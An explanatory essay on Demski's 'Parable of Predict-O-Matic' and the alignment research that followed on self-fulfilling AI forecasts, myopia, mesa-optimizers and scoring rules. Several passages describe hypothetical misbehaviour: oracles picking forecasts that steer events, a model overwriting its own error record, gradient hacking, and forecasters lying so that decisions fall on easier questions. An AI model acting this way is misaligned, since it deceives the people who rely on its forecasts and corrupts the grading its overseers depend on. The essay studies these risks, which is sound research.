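# Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" and its reassessment in LessWrong's 2019 Review

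## The story and what its author meant by it

"The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is a short story about a machine that predicts anything its users ask about, and whose predictions change what happens next. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), published it on 15 October 2019 on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence. The story moves through a series of conversations in which an intern, an engineer, a mathematician and an economist offer conflicting theories of how the machine will behave. About a year later the forum's users voted on the story in the 2019 Review, their retrospective on that year's posts.

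The story is the second of six posts in Demski's 2019 sequence *Partial Agency*, which he introduces as an attempt to take apart his own concept of agency. On 17 October he posted a commentary, "Random Thoughts on Predict-O-Matic", in which he explains how far he would defend what the characters say. The account of the characters below comes from that commentary and from other readers' replies, not from the story.

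### A forecast that moves a share price

Predict-O-Matic is what alignment researchers call an oracle, which Rubi and Johannes define in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) as an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action in the world. Oracles are appealing because such a system seems to have few ways of doing harm, but its answers still have effects. Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle forecasting the stock market. Whether it predicts a rise or a fall, people trade on the forecast and push prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would be a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true at least partly because someone made it.

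Publishing a forecast can also make it false. John Maxwell's reply to the story, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), describes a stock analyst who thinks that Acme Corp is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. If the analyst published a column saying so, investors might dump the stock, and Acme would no longer be overvalued. So the analyst drops that column and looks for one that will still be true after investors have read it. Such a forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it remains correct once the effect of announcing it is counted.

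The definition is easy to put in symbols. Let p be the probability that the oracle announces, and f(p) the probability that the event then has. A fixed point is any p for which f(p) = p. If f is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome, a theorem of Brouwer's guarantees at least one. There may well be more. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, for readers who will decide on that basis whether to withdraw their money. They suppose that

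f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper could print any of the three and be right. The middle one is fragile, though. Print 70% and the chance of a run becomes about 72%; a forecaster who keeps revising the number to match will climb towards 90%. Print 50% and the chance becomes about 48%, and the same revisions lead down to 10%.

The problem predates AI. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces it to a debate from the 1920s to the 1950s about whether anyone can predict social events in public at all. Participants included the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the sociologist Robert Merton.

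The story also depends on two ideas about how a predictor might pursue accuracy. One is myopia, which means optimizing each answer by itself. A non-myopic oracle might give a slightly worse forecast of today's share price if the market's reaction made next month's prices much easier to forecast, but a myopic one never would. Myopia doesn't settle the choice between "rise" and "fall", because both are accurate answers to today's question. A perfectly myopic oracle could still favour one of them for some other reason.

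The other idea is the inner optimizer. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs score well. The training procedure is therefore an optimizer, because it searches through possible models for a good one, but the trained model usually isn't an optimizer itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares such a model to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. But training could also produce a model that does search, ranking possible outputs by a goal that no programmer wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues call this a mesa-optimizer. A share-price oracle of this sort might forecast well throughout training and later choose its forecasts for their effect on the market. Hubinger and colleagues published their paper four months before the story came out, and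 they thank Demski, among others, for comments. They warn against picturing a mesa-optimizer as a little agent inside the network, because they mean the network itself. Demski uses the idea more loosely and sometimes speaks of a sub-agent.

### The characters' theories

The intern, who speaks first, points out that there can be multiple fixed points, meaning several predictions that would each come true if announced. Accuracy alone then doesn't determine which one Predict-O-Matic should give, so it has to choose among futures on some other basis. In Heitzig's recent version of the argument, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. A high probability attracts money and effort, and a low one drives them away. Whichever self-consistent number the oracle reports, it has made a decision about her company using a criterion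 that wasn't in her question.

Demski thinks the intern is describing a real but unusual kind of system. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, explicitly models its fixed points and chooses between them, so its designers can have it pick the best one by some criterion. It finds them by exhaustive search, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Typical machine learning doesn't explicitly model fixed points or choose between them. In his comments on Maxwell's post, Demski says this difference matters because a system that explicitly solves for fixed points has "handles" that someone, or something, could use to steer the world. Its designers have to deal with these handles, even if only by picking a fixed point at random.

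In the passage Maxwell quotes, the engineer argues that the machine's answer isn't really separate from the observation it expects. The probability of the observation given the prediction is then just the probability of an event given that same event, which has to be 1. Demski later confirmed that he meant "given" in the ordinary sense of conditional probability, and agreed that the statement is true more or less by definition. The argument therefore doesn't establish which prediction the machine will arrive at, or whether the machine can know its own answer while still working it out, which Maxwell doubts. Later in the story, the engineer suggests that a system trained to minimize prediction error might end up maximizing it. Demski calls this a speculative conjecture he thought of while writing.

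The mathematician explains that each time an outcome comes in, the learning procedure adjusts Predict-O-Matic so that its outputs look more like what was observed. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, would optimize its score more strategically. In the commentary, Demski treats this as the critical distinction. He describes Predict-O-Matic's kind of learning in two steps: the system receives information about what it should have output, and the update moves it towards a system that would have output that. Suppose Predict-O-Matic gave a 40% chance that a share would rise, and the share rose. The update raises the system's probability for similar cases, regardless of whether a different forecast would have produced a different price. Demski considers calling all learning of this kind "imitative learning", since it includes much of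 what textbooks class as unsupervised learning as well as supervised learning, but he dislikes the overlap with "imitation learning", which already means something else.

The mathematician concludes that learning needn't end in a self-fulfilling prophecy. The forecasts could instead cycle or wander forever, depending on the learning rule and the world being predicted. For example, people might avoid a bar whenever a forecast says it will be crowded, so that announcing a probability p of a crowd makes the true probability 1 − p. The only fixed point is 50%. A forecaster who starts at 80% and always moves the whole way to the latest result will alternate between 80% and 20%, while one who moves only part of the way each time will settle at 50%. Demski compares the situation to fashion. Common knowledge of a trend can lock it in, as happened for a long time with neckties in business, while other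 trends lose their point as soon as everyone follows them.

A system that never looks for fixed points can still produce self-fulfilling forecasts, so it would be a mistake to read the mathematician as ruling them out. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, which he wrote after long discussion with Demski, Steven Byrnes (2021) gives an example where ordinary error correction is enough. People secretly watch an algorithm's running guesses about share prices. When it repeatedly predicts a rise, they buy, and the price goes up. When it repeatedly predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against shares. Its predictions of a rise therefore come true more often than its predictions of a fall, and over time it stops predicting falls altogether, without anyone intending this or the algorithm searching for it.

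The economist first likens the learning algorithm to a decision market, where traders bet on what would follow from each of several options and the prices determine which option is taken. Later the economist decides that a prediction market is the better comparison. In a prediction market, traders bet on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. This brings the economist closer to the mathematician, since both now describe a process for getting beliefs right, which is much narrower than general decision-making. The machine still isn't necessarily safe, because traders in a prediction market may profit from influencing the events they bet on. Demski admits that this part of the story is loose and says the economist proposes a new model without dealing with much of what the others have already said.

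### Demski's own position

The story presents all this largely as an argument about whether things will be fine or go terribly wrong. But Demski writes in the commentary that his main concern was to understand how such a system behaves, not to build safe oracles or make sure that trained systems have the right goals. Guaranteed-myopic and guaranteed-non-myopic systems would be good for different purposes.

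The sequence's opening post, also called *Partial Agency* (2019), explains where this interest came from. When beliefs and reality don't match, we expect a good reasoner to change the beliefs, but an oracle could in principle also reduce its errors by making the world fit its forecasts. Demski uses "partial agency" to mean optimizing through some channels of influence while leaving others alone, and he is puzzled that it is so common. He had previously assumed that capable agents would tend towards full agency, using every channel open to them, and that attempts to engineer anything less would probably fail. In the post he puts that view aside to study the phenomenon descriptively, and tentatively suggests that ordinary learning produces partial agents by default. Predict-O-Matic is a test of that suggestion, since predicting without steering is about the clearest case of partial agency there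 is.

Demski doesn't endorse any of the characters' views. He says fiction was easier to write than an essay, partly because characters can explain their views confidently without the caveats he would have needed to add. He partly intended the ending to mean that "no one got it right, because this stuff is very complicated".

There was a second idea behind the ending. Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper on mesa-optimizers, pointed out to Demski that every character talks about how the machine will perform in the limit of long training and ignores inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. He said this bias might produce an inner optimizer. Demski agreed and called the ending a bit of a nod to that possibility, although the text actually hints at gradient hacking, in which a trained system behaves so as to influence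 how further training will change it. Gradient hacking requires a system that can already influence its own training, whereas inductive bias could produce an inner optimizer without any scheming by the system.

Readers nonetheless tended to take the story as a warning. Byrnes cites it as an example of how a system trained on predictions can learn to manipulate the world. Maxwell offered $100 to the first commenter who could crisply explain how something might go wrong with his own version of the machine, which had no special awareness of itself. Demski answered that he was out of touch with the "goes wrong" framing, and asked which of several outcomes would count. The machine might sacrifice accuracy on one question to gain it on later ones, which needn't involve any planning. It might stay myopic but choose self-fulfilling forecasts to score well on single questions, or it might merely drift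 into such forecasts. It might manipulate the world towards some other end. He also listed the possibility that its forecasts could upset self-fulfilling expectations that society already relies on, such as the shared belief that money will keep its value.

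## Would a trained predictor make its own forecasts come true?

In *Partial Agency*, Demski gives a reason to expect ordinary training to produce a myopic predictor. In supervised learning, the training procedure compares each answer with the correct one and adjusts the parts of the network that produced it. Suppose a share-price oracle could shade this month's forecast in a way that made next month's price much easier to predict. Training would weaken the patterns in the network that did the shading, because they made this month's forecast slightly worse. Next month's forecast would be very accurate, but training would strengthen whichever patterns produced it. Other patterns may be just as able to give that easy answer without having made the earlier forecast worse, and Demski compares them to parasites. Unless the shading patterns happen to collect most of the later reward themselves,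 training favors patterns that answer each month's question as well as possible. Reinforcement learning can reward an early sacrifice because it tracks which earlier actions helped to bring about later rewards.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested in the comments that the effect comes from most learning algorithms' assumption that data points are independent draws from a fixed source. Under that assumption, they cannot represent one answer influencing the next question. Demski replied that the argument also works for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that drops the assumption. It keeps a weight on every computable hypothesis and raises the weights of those that predict well. If a heavily weighted hypothesis makes less accurate predictions now so that later events are easier to predict, a lightly weighted rival can make the same easy predictions later without the earlier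 loss of accuracy. The rival gains weight until the first hypothesis has too little influence on the overall forecast to continue the manipulation.

Demski doesn't think this rules out inner optimizers. If a single coherent structure does both the shading and the later exploiting, it gets all the credit, and parasites can't easily benefit from a strategy too complicated for them to follow. Wei Dai, another commenter, argued that even a perfectly myopic model could cheat on the current question, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to overwrite the stored record of its own error. Hubinger said he would be very surprised to see this, because a goal defined in terms of a memory location requires a complicated model of the computer. Wei Dai answered that with enough training on varied data, such a goal would eventually score better than a simpler one. Demski's intuition was that Hubinger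 was probably right, but he agreed with Wei Dai that myopia may be a weaker property than fitting beliefs to the world and never the world to beliefs.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the protection can fail when a second layer of training is added to the first. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs, as a recommendation system does when it changes users' tastes or drives some users away. They found that adding meta-learning, in which an outer training loop tunes the inner one, could bring out an incentive to exploit such changes. In their toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners raised their scores this way. Something similar could happen even if no one intends to use meta-learning. Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to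 fixed point predictions*, point out that if a search compares learning algorithms by their total error over a long run, it will select for those that steer outcomes.

### Does the predictor know that it is the predictor?

The arguments so far concern forecasts that sacrifice accuracy on one question to gain it on another. Demski's credit argument doesn't rule out a self-fulfilling forecast, because such a forecast is correct and sacrifices no accuracy. Maxwell offered a separate reason to think a predictor wouldn't search for one.

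Maxwell calls current learning algorithms "Cartesian dualists" about themselves. If such an algorithm is given data about itself, it will look for patterns as it would in any other data. Its model of the world may come to include a machine called Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate forecasts, but nothing marks that machine as special. To pick a self-fulfilling forecast, the system would have to take a candidate answer, work out what would happen if it gave that answer, and try another if the outcome didn't match. The stock analyst in Maxwell's example does this before publishing a column, but Maxwell argues that this is a separate task from forecasting, which somebody would have to build into the system. An ordinary predictive model turns input data into an output, and that output can't be among the inputs because the model hasn't produced it yet.

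Maxwell imagines a predictor that models the whole world coarsely and adds detail wherever it matters most for the question. If the right forecast depends heavily on what the machine is about to say, the predictor may model itself in detail, and it then has to simulate a machine that is simulating a machine, and so on forever. A practical system would stop at some point and use something cruder, such as its own track record. If that record showed gloomy forecasts that came true, the system might forecast more gloom, but it wouldn't have selected that forecast for being self-fulfilling.

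A commenter called Bunthut gave a counterexample to this. Suppose the predictor's crude model is that the metal box on the desk always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks the box how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how hard the person works to protect the records, which depends on what the box tells them. A low probability will discourage them from securing the files and push them towards paper, which needs paperclips. Using its crude model, and without endless simulation, the predictor concludes that the box will give the lowest probability that would prove correct once announced. That number is accurate, so the predictor reports it, and the crude model turns out to be true. Bunthut doesn't explain why a predictor would start with such an odd belief about itself, but the example shows that such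 a belief could persist after being tested against the evidence.

Hubinger argued against the dualism. If the training data contains enough information about the predictor, the network has to build some model of itself. It then has two descriptions of the same process, one in the machinery that makes predictions and another in its model of the world. Training favours simple models, and using the same machinery for both is simpler. Such a network would in effect identify itself with the predictor it finds in the world.

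Maxwell compared this to expecting a zip program to compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself". People don't understand neuroscience just by having brains, and a model trained by gradient descent (the usual method of repeatedly adjusting a network's numbers to reduce its error) isn't necessarily good at predicting gradient descent. Hubinger replied that the relevant knowledge is knowledge of one's own behaviour, which people have without knowing any neuroscience. In a language model such as GPT-2, the trained numbers already contain nearly everything about how it predicts, so a second copy of them would be wasteful.

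They didn't reach agreement. Hubinger seems to have the stronger case on the narrow point, at least for large networks whose data describes them in detail. But a shared self-model only makes it easier for a system to foresee its own answer. Hubinger's argument from simplicity doesn't by itself show that the system would also compare possible answers by their effects.

### Past data or live outcomes

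Lukas Finnveden thought Maxwell was focusing on the wrong thing, because gradient descent keeps whatever gets low error, whether or not the model is dualist. He argued that if a model's forecasts affect the outcomes used to grade it, a model that happens to make self-fulfilling forecasts will be right more often, and training will favour it. Maxwell answered that gradient descent searches for the parameters that best fit a given set of situations and outcomes, and doesn't factor in how a future forecast might change a future dataset.

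Finnveden eventually traced the disagreement with Maxwell to "you imagining offline learning, while I'm imagining online learning". In offline learning, the training set exists before the model makes any predictions, so the predictions can't alter the outcomes in it. Finnveden agreed that a model trained this way and then frozen would probably be dualist. In online learning, the model predicts something that hasn't happened yet and is then trained on what happens. Maxwell said this sounded like reinforcement learning, which wasn't the design he had in mind. Finnveden worried that developers could move to online learning by accident. They might have the model forecast real events and train it on the outcomes, thinking of this as ordinary supervised learning, when its forecasts had in fact become more like actions.

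Demski's contribution makes the distinction less sharp. He describes someone who often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do it if they can see how. The early forecasts describe the person's habits, but hearing them makes those habits a little more regular. The machine learns the more regular pattern, especially the forecasts that work best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Together, the person and the learning algorithm arrive at a fixed point, though neither is searching for one. If the machine then learns to anticipate this drift, it will "jump ahead", and part of the search for a fixed point will happen inside the machine.

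Treutlein and Hudson later worked out what online gradient training does, and their result explains how Finnveden and Maxwell could each be partly right. As before, p is the announced probability and f(p) the resulting chance of the event. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let the score be −(p − y)². A supervised update treats y as given and pushes p in the direction 2(y − p). Since y equals 1 with probability f(p), the average push is

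2(f(p) − p),

which is zero only at a fixed point. In the bank-run example, this average push is what carries a forecast of 70% up towards 90%. With small enough steps, forecasts that start close to a fixed point will converge on it if the slope of f there is below 1. As Maxwell said, the update never considers how p affects y. The forecasts can become self-fulfilling anyway. However, the update has no tendency to prefer one fixed point to another, so where it ends up depends on where it started.

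Policy gradients, a standard reinforcement learning method, work differently. The system tries different forecasts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. A forecast gets credit for its whole score, including any part it earned by changing the outcome. If training continues while the system is in use, this method rewards the system for bringing about events that are easy to score well on, which is much closer to what people fear from an oracle.

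Even the milder result isn't always desirable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples of predictors that shape outcomes and match their probabilities exactly but explain none of the variation. A constant forecast of a 50% chance of crowding at the bar that people avoid when it looks likely to be crowded has the same limitation. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which night to go.

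### Kosoy's model of unintended drift

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the theory of learning, described the drift with a model simple enough to solve. In the model, the machine states its predictions by sampling, which means it outputs an answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns. This is sensible if someone asks for the next president's inauguration speech, because listing the probability of every possible speech is infeasible and the single most probable speech may be very atypical.

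The model has only two outcomes, A and B. A happens 99% of the time when the machine predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. Both predictions are almost completely self-fulfilling, but B is slightly more reliable.

The machine is a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis (its prior) and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. Every hypothesis it considers treats the rounds as independent, with the same unknown chance of A in each. None of them lets the outcome depend on the prediction, so none of them is true. Kosoy also assumes that the prior gives some probability to every interval of possible values for the chance of A, however narrow. Without that condition, a learner that had ruled out any chance of A below 20%, for example, could never predict B more than 80% of the time.

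Now suppose that the machine predicts B with frequency f. B happens on all of those rounds and on 1% of the rest, so its actual frequency is

f′ = f + 0.01(1 − f).

If the machine predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time. If it predicts B 90% of the time, B happens 90.1% of the time. B happens slightly more often than predicted, so the learner revises upwards, which makes B more common again. The two frequencies match only when the machine always predicts B, and Kosoy concludes that it will end up doing so. It would do so even if B were much worse for everyone concerned.

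The drift can be extremely slow, though. A learner that starts with a uniform prior predicts B half the time at first. Because it weights all past rounds equally, each new round moves its estimate less than the one before, and after a million rounds it predicts B only about 56% of the time on average. The drift would be much faster if the learner discounted old evidence or if the two predictions differed more in reliability. The model shows the direction of the drift, which requires no self-awareness, planning or search for fixed points.

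This is compatible with Demski's credit argument, even for Bayesian learners. His manipulator loses to its rivals because it sacrifices accuracy, which predicting B does not require. Kosoy adds that real learning algorithms only approximate Bayesian inference but probably show the same feedback. She also warns that a rich enough set of hypotheses could include agents with their own goals. Such an agent could predict accurately until it had enough weight, then make one prediction designed for its irreversible effects.

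### How developers train forecasting models now

Developers now train language models to forecast world events, and most of the recent work uses events that have already happened, as in the case Maxwell describes. The main reason is speed. *OpenForecaster*, which describes an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, explains that waiting for future events would be "too slow a feedback loop". A language model has no information about events after its training data ends, so developers can train it to forecast later events whose outcomes are already known. The OpenForecaster team turned news articles into about 52,000 questions this way.

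Other researchers do much the same. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and relevant news headlines. For *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues generated all their questions and outcomes before training, and describe the outcomes as independent of the model. The forecasting company Mantic reports in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that it used about 10,000 past questions and stored the background research for each in advance. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search the web, but only for material from before each question's cutoff date.

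All of these projects train with reinforcement learning, which Maxwell had set aside as a different design. With fixed data, this makes less difference than he might have expected. In *Future-as-Label*, the model answers each question four times, and training favours the answers that score above the average of the four. All four are scored against the same recorded outcome, so no answer can score higher by changing it. This safeguard depends on the data being fixed. If developers applied the same policy gradients to published forecasts that people acted on, training would start to reward forecasts for influencing outcomes. Turtel and colleagues mention that feedback loops during deployment are "under active exploration", though they didn't test any.

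Reinforcement learning can also be myopic in Demski's sense if its designers assign credit narrowly. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, having it forecast each event on several dates before the answer was known. In one version, the model keeps notes from date to date, so its early notes can help or hurt its later forecasts. Training rewards each forecast only for its own immediate score and gives the early notes no explicit credit for later success. Ye and colleagues treat this as a limitation and leave longer-range credit to future work. Better notes would presumably improve forecasts, so developers have an ordinary commercial reason to remove this kind of myopia.

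*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest exception to training on past events. Each evening at 20:00 its system collects questions about the following day, and the model searches the web and gives probabilities. At 20:30 the next evening the system looks up the answers, scores the stored forecasts and updates the model. Over eight days with 500 questions a day, the forecasts of three small models generally improved.

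The timing makes this online learning, but Finnveden was concerned with whether forecasts influence outcomes. The training loop stores the forecasts until the answers arrive, and doesn't depend on anyone reading them in the meantime. One sample question asks whether the high in Dallas will be 84–85°F, which no forecast will change. A live system whose forecasts reach nobody is still on Maxwell's side as far as influence goes. Publishing the forecasts to an audience willing to act on them would be enough to move it to the other side.

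Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, also run a live loop of next-day forecasts, and they guard against one form of influence. One part of their system gathers evidence and another turns it into a probability. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the second part, using evidence saved while the question was still open, so the trained part can't affect the evidence it receives. Without this separation, they say, training could have taught the system to manufacture evidence that contained the answer. The precaution protects the model's inputs but wouldn't prevent a forecast from changing the event itself.

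Data about past events can still reflect a predictor's influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a deployed model's predictions change its surroundings, and developers then retrain the model on data from those changed surroundings. Although each round of training is offline, the model's earlier predictions affect the data used in later rounds. Maxwell conceded that a predictor trained on its own past forecasts and their outcomes might learn to make more self-fulfilling forecasts.

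*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) raises the possibility that a model trained entirely on historical data could generalize badly once it is in use and can take its own effect on outcomes into account. During training, a model that optimizes for accurate answers and one that optimizes for high scores by any available means would behave identically, because neither could affect past outcomes. Developers therefore can't use the historical data to determine which of the two they have.

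## Does rewarding accuracy reward steering events?

A forecaster that wanted the best possible score, and could influence the events it forecasts, would seem to have a reason to make the world more predictable. In his commentary, Demski argues for the opposite conclusion when he explains the engineer's conjecture that a machine trained to reduce prediction error might end up increasing it. His argument starts from prediction markets, where traders make money by correcting other people's mistakes.

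### Paying for surprises

Suppose a market pays each trader for reducing the squared error of its forecast. The market gives an event a 10% chance, a trader moves the forecast to 100%, and the event happens. The error falls from 0.81 to 0, so the trader earns 0.81. If the market had started at 90%, the trader would have earned only 0.01. A trader who could secretly cause either event would make 81 times as much from causing the 10% event. Demski argues that paying people to reduce the error of your predictions looks exactly like paying them to make the world more chaotic.

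The incentive comes from comparing each forecast with an earlier one. A forecaster rewarded only for its own accuracy gains nothing from other people's mistakes and does best when events are easy to predict.

A commenter, Isnasene, suggested how something similar could happen inside a single machine that contains competing prediction strategies. A strategy that made surprising self-fulfilling forecasts would be right when the others were wrong, so it would gain influence and they would lose it. It could do this without losing any accuracy, so the suggestion is compatible with myopia. Demski saw several problems with the suggestion and remained unsure what to think.

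He also tried to state the idea more generally. Let x be the machine's predictions, y the events, and A(x, y) the accuracy of the predictions. Training improves A by changing x and does not favour any particular y. If some part of the system can change y, it can gain credit by altering events so that the current predictions fail and then correcting them. This favours events that are surprising given current expectations, which needn't be hard to predict. If everyone expects a share price to rise, a guaranteed fall is surprising but easy to forecast for whoever is causing it. Demski nonetheless thought that many repetitions would push events towards being as unpredictable as possible.

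A system like this would raise accuracy through one channel and lower it through the other, so no single goal describes its behaviour. Demski compares it to a game in which the system learns to fight with itself, and considers it a possible example of partial agency. But he notes that an oracle that affects the world only through its predictions can't adjust x and y separately, because every change to the forecast changes both. He concludes that he doesn't "particularly trust" any of this reasoning.

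Oesterheld and colleagues later proved a more reassuring result for markets in which traders can influence events only through the published forecast. In their model, each trader submits a forecast, the market publishes a weighted average, and each trader's score depends on the accuracy of their own submission. A trader with a small weight can barely move the average, so almost the only way to score well is to be accurate. If every trader has a small weight, the published forecast is close to a fixed point in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their submission. If one trader has a large weight, the published forecast may be inaccurate even though the small traders' submissions are still accurate. The theorem also doesn't apply to the trader in the illustration above, who causes events by other means.

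These arguments all concern which behaviour would score best after long training, so Hubinger's objection that the story's characters ignore inductive bias applies here too. Demski noted, however, that inductive bias is a complicated notion for a system that isn't fully Bayesian. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that a trained model may pursue some other objective on new questions. The results below describe what a score rewards, and they predict behaviour only if the forecaster maximizes its score.

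### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

A proper scoring rule is a way of grading forecasts under which honest probabilities get the best expected score, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error, where lower is better, is the best-known example. A made-up case shows what happens when the forecast does affect the outcome. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a petrol shortage leads some drivers to fill their tanks early, so that the true chance of a shortage becomes

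q = 0.2 + 0.5p.

The only fixed point is p = 0.4. The expected squared error of any forecast is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is a penalty for inaccuracy. The second is the variance, the error that remains even when the forecast matches the true chance, because the outcome is still uncertain. It is largest when q is 50%. Announcing 40% gives a penalty of 0 and a variance of 0.24. Announcing 0% makes the true chance 20%, which gives a penalty of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, for a total of 0.20. The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, so the best-scoring forecast is 0%, even though it is false. It scores better because it keeps drivers calm, which makes a shortage less likely and the outcome easier to predict.

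Repeated refitting leads to the fixed point instead, much as supervised updates do. Suppose the forecaster sets each new forecast to the frequency of shortages observed under the last one. Starting from 80%, it will announce 60%, then 50%, then 45%, gradually approaching 40%.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond squared error. They consider an expert who knows how its forecasts affect the outcome and works for someone who doesn't. For any scoring rule under which honesty is ordinarily the unique best policy, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they can construct a situation in which that probability is the only fixed point and some other forecast scores better. This can happen even when a ten-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by less than ten points.

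They also prove that such situations are typical. If the relationship between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and best-scoring. A very small departure from an accurate forecast barely reduces accuracy, but it usually changes how predictable the event is by a larger amount. Shifting the forecast slightly in one direction or the other therefore improves the score.

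For squared error with two outcomes, their bound implies that the best-scoring forecast can differ from the true probability by at most half the slope of f, which turns the announced probability p into the true one. The slope in the petrol example is 0.5, so the limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual gap is 20. Weak influence can still matter when an event is rare. If the true chance is 0.08 + 0.2p, the fixed point is 10%, but the best-scoring forecast is again 0%, and the event then happens 8% of the time.

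Changing the scoring rule can help in principle. When there are only two outcomes and the slope of f has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that makes the gap as small as they like. But they prove that any rule with this guarantee must make the stakes vary enormously from one probability to another. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

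Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five outcomes and 1,000 randomly generated linear relationships between forecast and outcome; 948 of the runs finished in time. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10, about the same as wrongly shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138, equivalent to a shift of roughly ten points. The location of the fixed point predicted the size of the error better than the strength of the forecast's influence did. Because they generated that influence at random rather than measuring it in a real setting, the simulations can't show how large such errors would be in practice.

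Even a forecaster restricted to accurate answers would score better with some than with others. The bank-run example had fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster maximizing its score would avoid 60% but have no reason to choose between the other two, although one of them probably destroys the bank. The score in this example therefore partly determines which future the machine picks, whereas the intern in the story worried that accuracy doesn't determine this. The score doesn't take anyone's welfare into account.

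Since the trouble comes from the variance, one remedy is to stop charging the forecaster for it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove a general impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules and then propose scoring only an estimate of the inaccuracy penalty. Suppose the forecaster announces p for n similar cases, and the event happens in a fraction r of them. For squared error, the estimate is

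(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

where the second term corrects for chance variation in r. If the forecaster announces 0% for 100 petrol stations' districts and 20 have shortages, the estimated penalty is about 0.038. If it announces 40% and 40 have shortages, the estimate is about −0.002, and on average an accurate forecast gets exactly 0. Honesty now wins. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes for the same forecast, though, so it can't grade a forecast of a single election. It also treats all fixed points alike. The forecaster no longer has a reason to avoid 60% in the bank-run case, but it has no reason to choose 10% over 90% either.

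### Asking what each action would lead to

Another approach is to ask questions whose answers the forecast can't change. Maxwell suggested this in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, his follow-up to the post on the dualist machine. People would first ask the machine what will happen if they ignore its predictions, and perhaps those of any other very powerful predictor. If they dislike the answer, they could then ask what will happen if they take a particular action.

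Boeken and colleagues give an example of a question that can be answered only if the forecast specifies the government's response. A forecast of many Covid-19 infections leads the government to impose social distancing, which keeps infections low, while a forecast of few leads it to do nothing, and infections rise. Both forecasts are therefore wrong, but a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government decides. Specifying the response works when a forecast affects events only through people's response to it, because the forecast then has no further effect on the outcome.

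*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, examines a problem that this creates, which Othman and Sandholm identified in 2010. Suppose that action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has a 25% chance, and that the decision-maker will take whichever looks better. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance but is honest about B, the decision-maker takes B, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false, because nobody tries A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the best-looking action.

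One way around their result is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. This requires the decision-maker to assign a numerical value to every outcome, and Hudson points out that specifying human values this way is a famously difficult part of AI alignment.

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and rewards each for its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the decision towards an easier question then raises everyone's accuracy equally, so no forecaster gains from it. Suppose both forecasters falsely give A a 20% chance, so the decision-maker takes B and both score 0. Then one forecaster switches to the truth about A. If the decision-maker relies on the most favourable forecast for each action, the decision changes to A. The truthful forecaster's expected error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the truthful forecaster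 can expect to score 0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasters are honest about it. Among rules that treat actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones like this can work. Hudson concludes that this kind of honesty is very unlikely to arise by accident.

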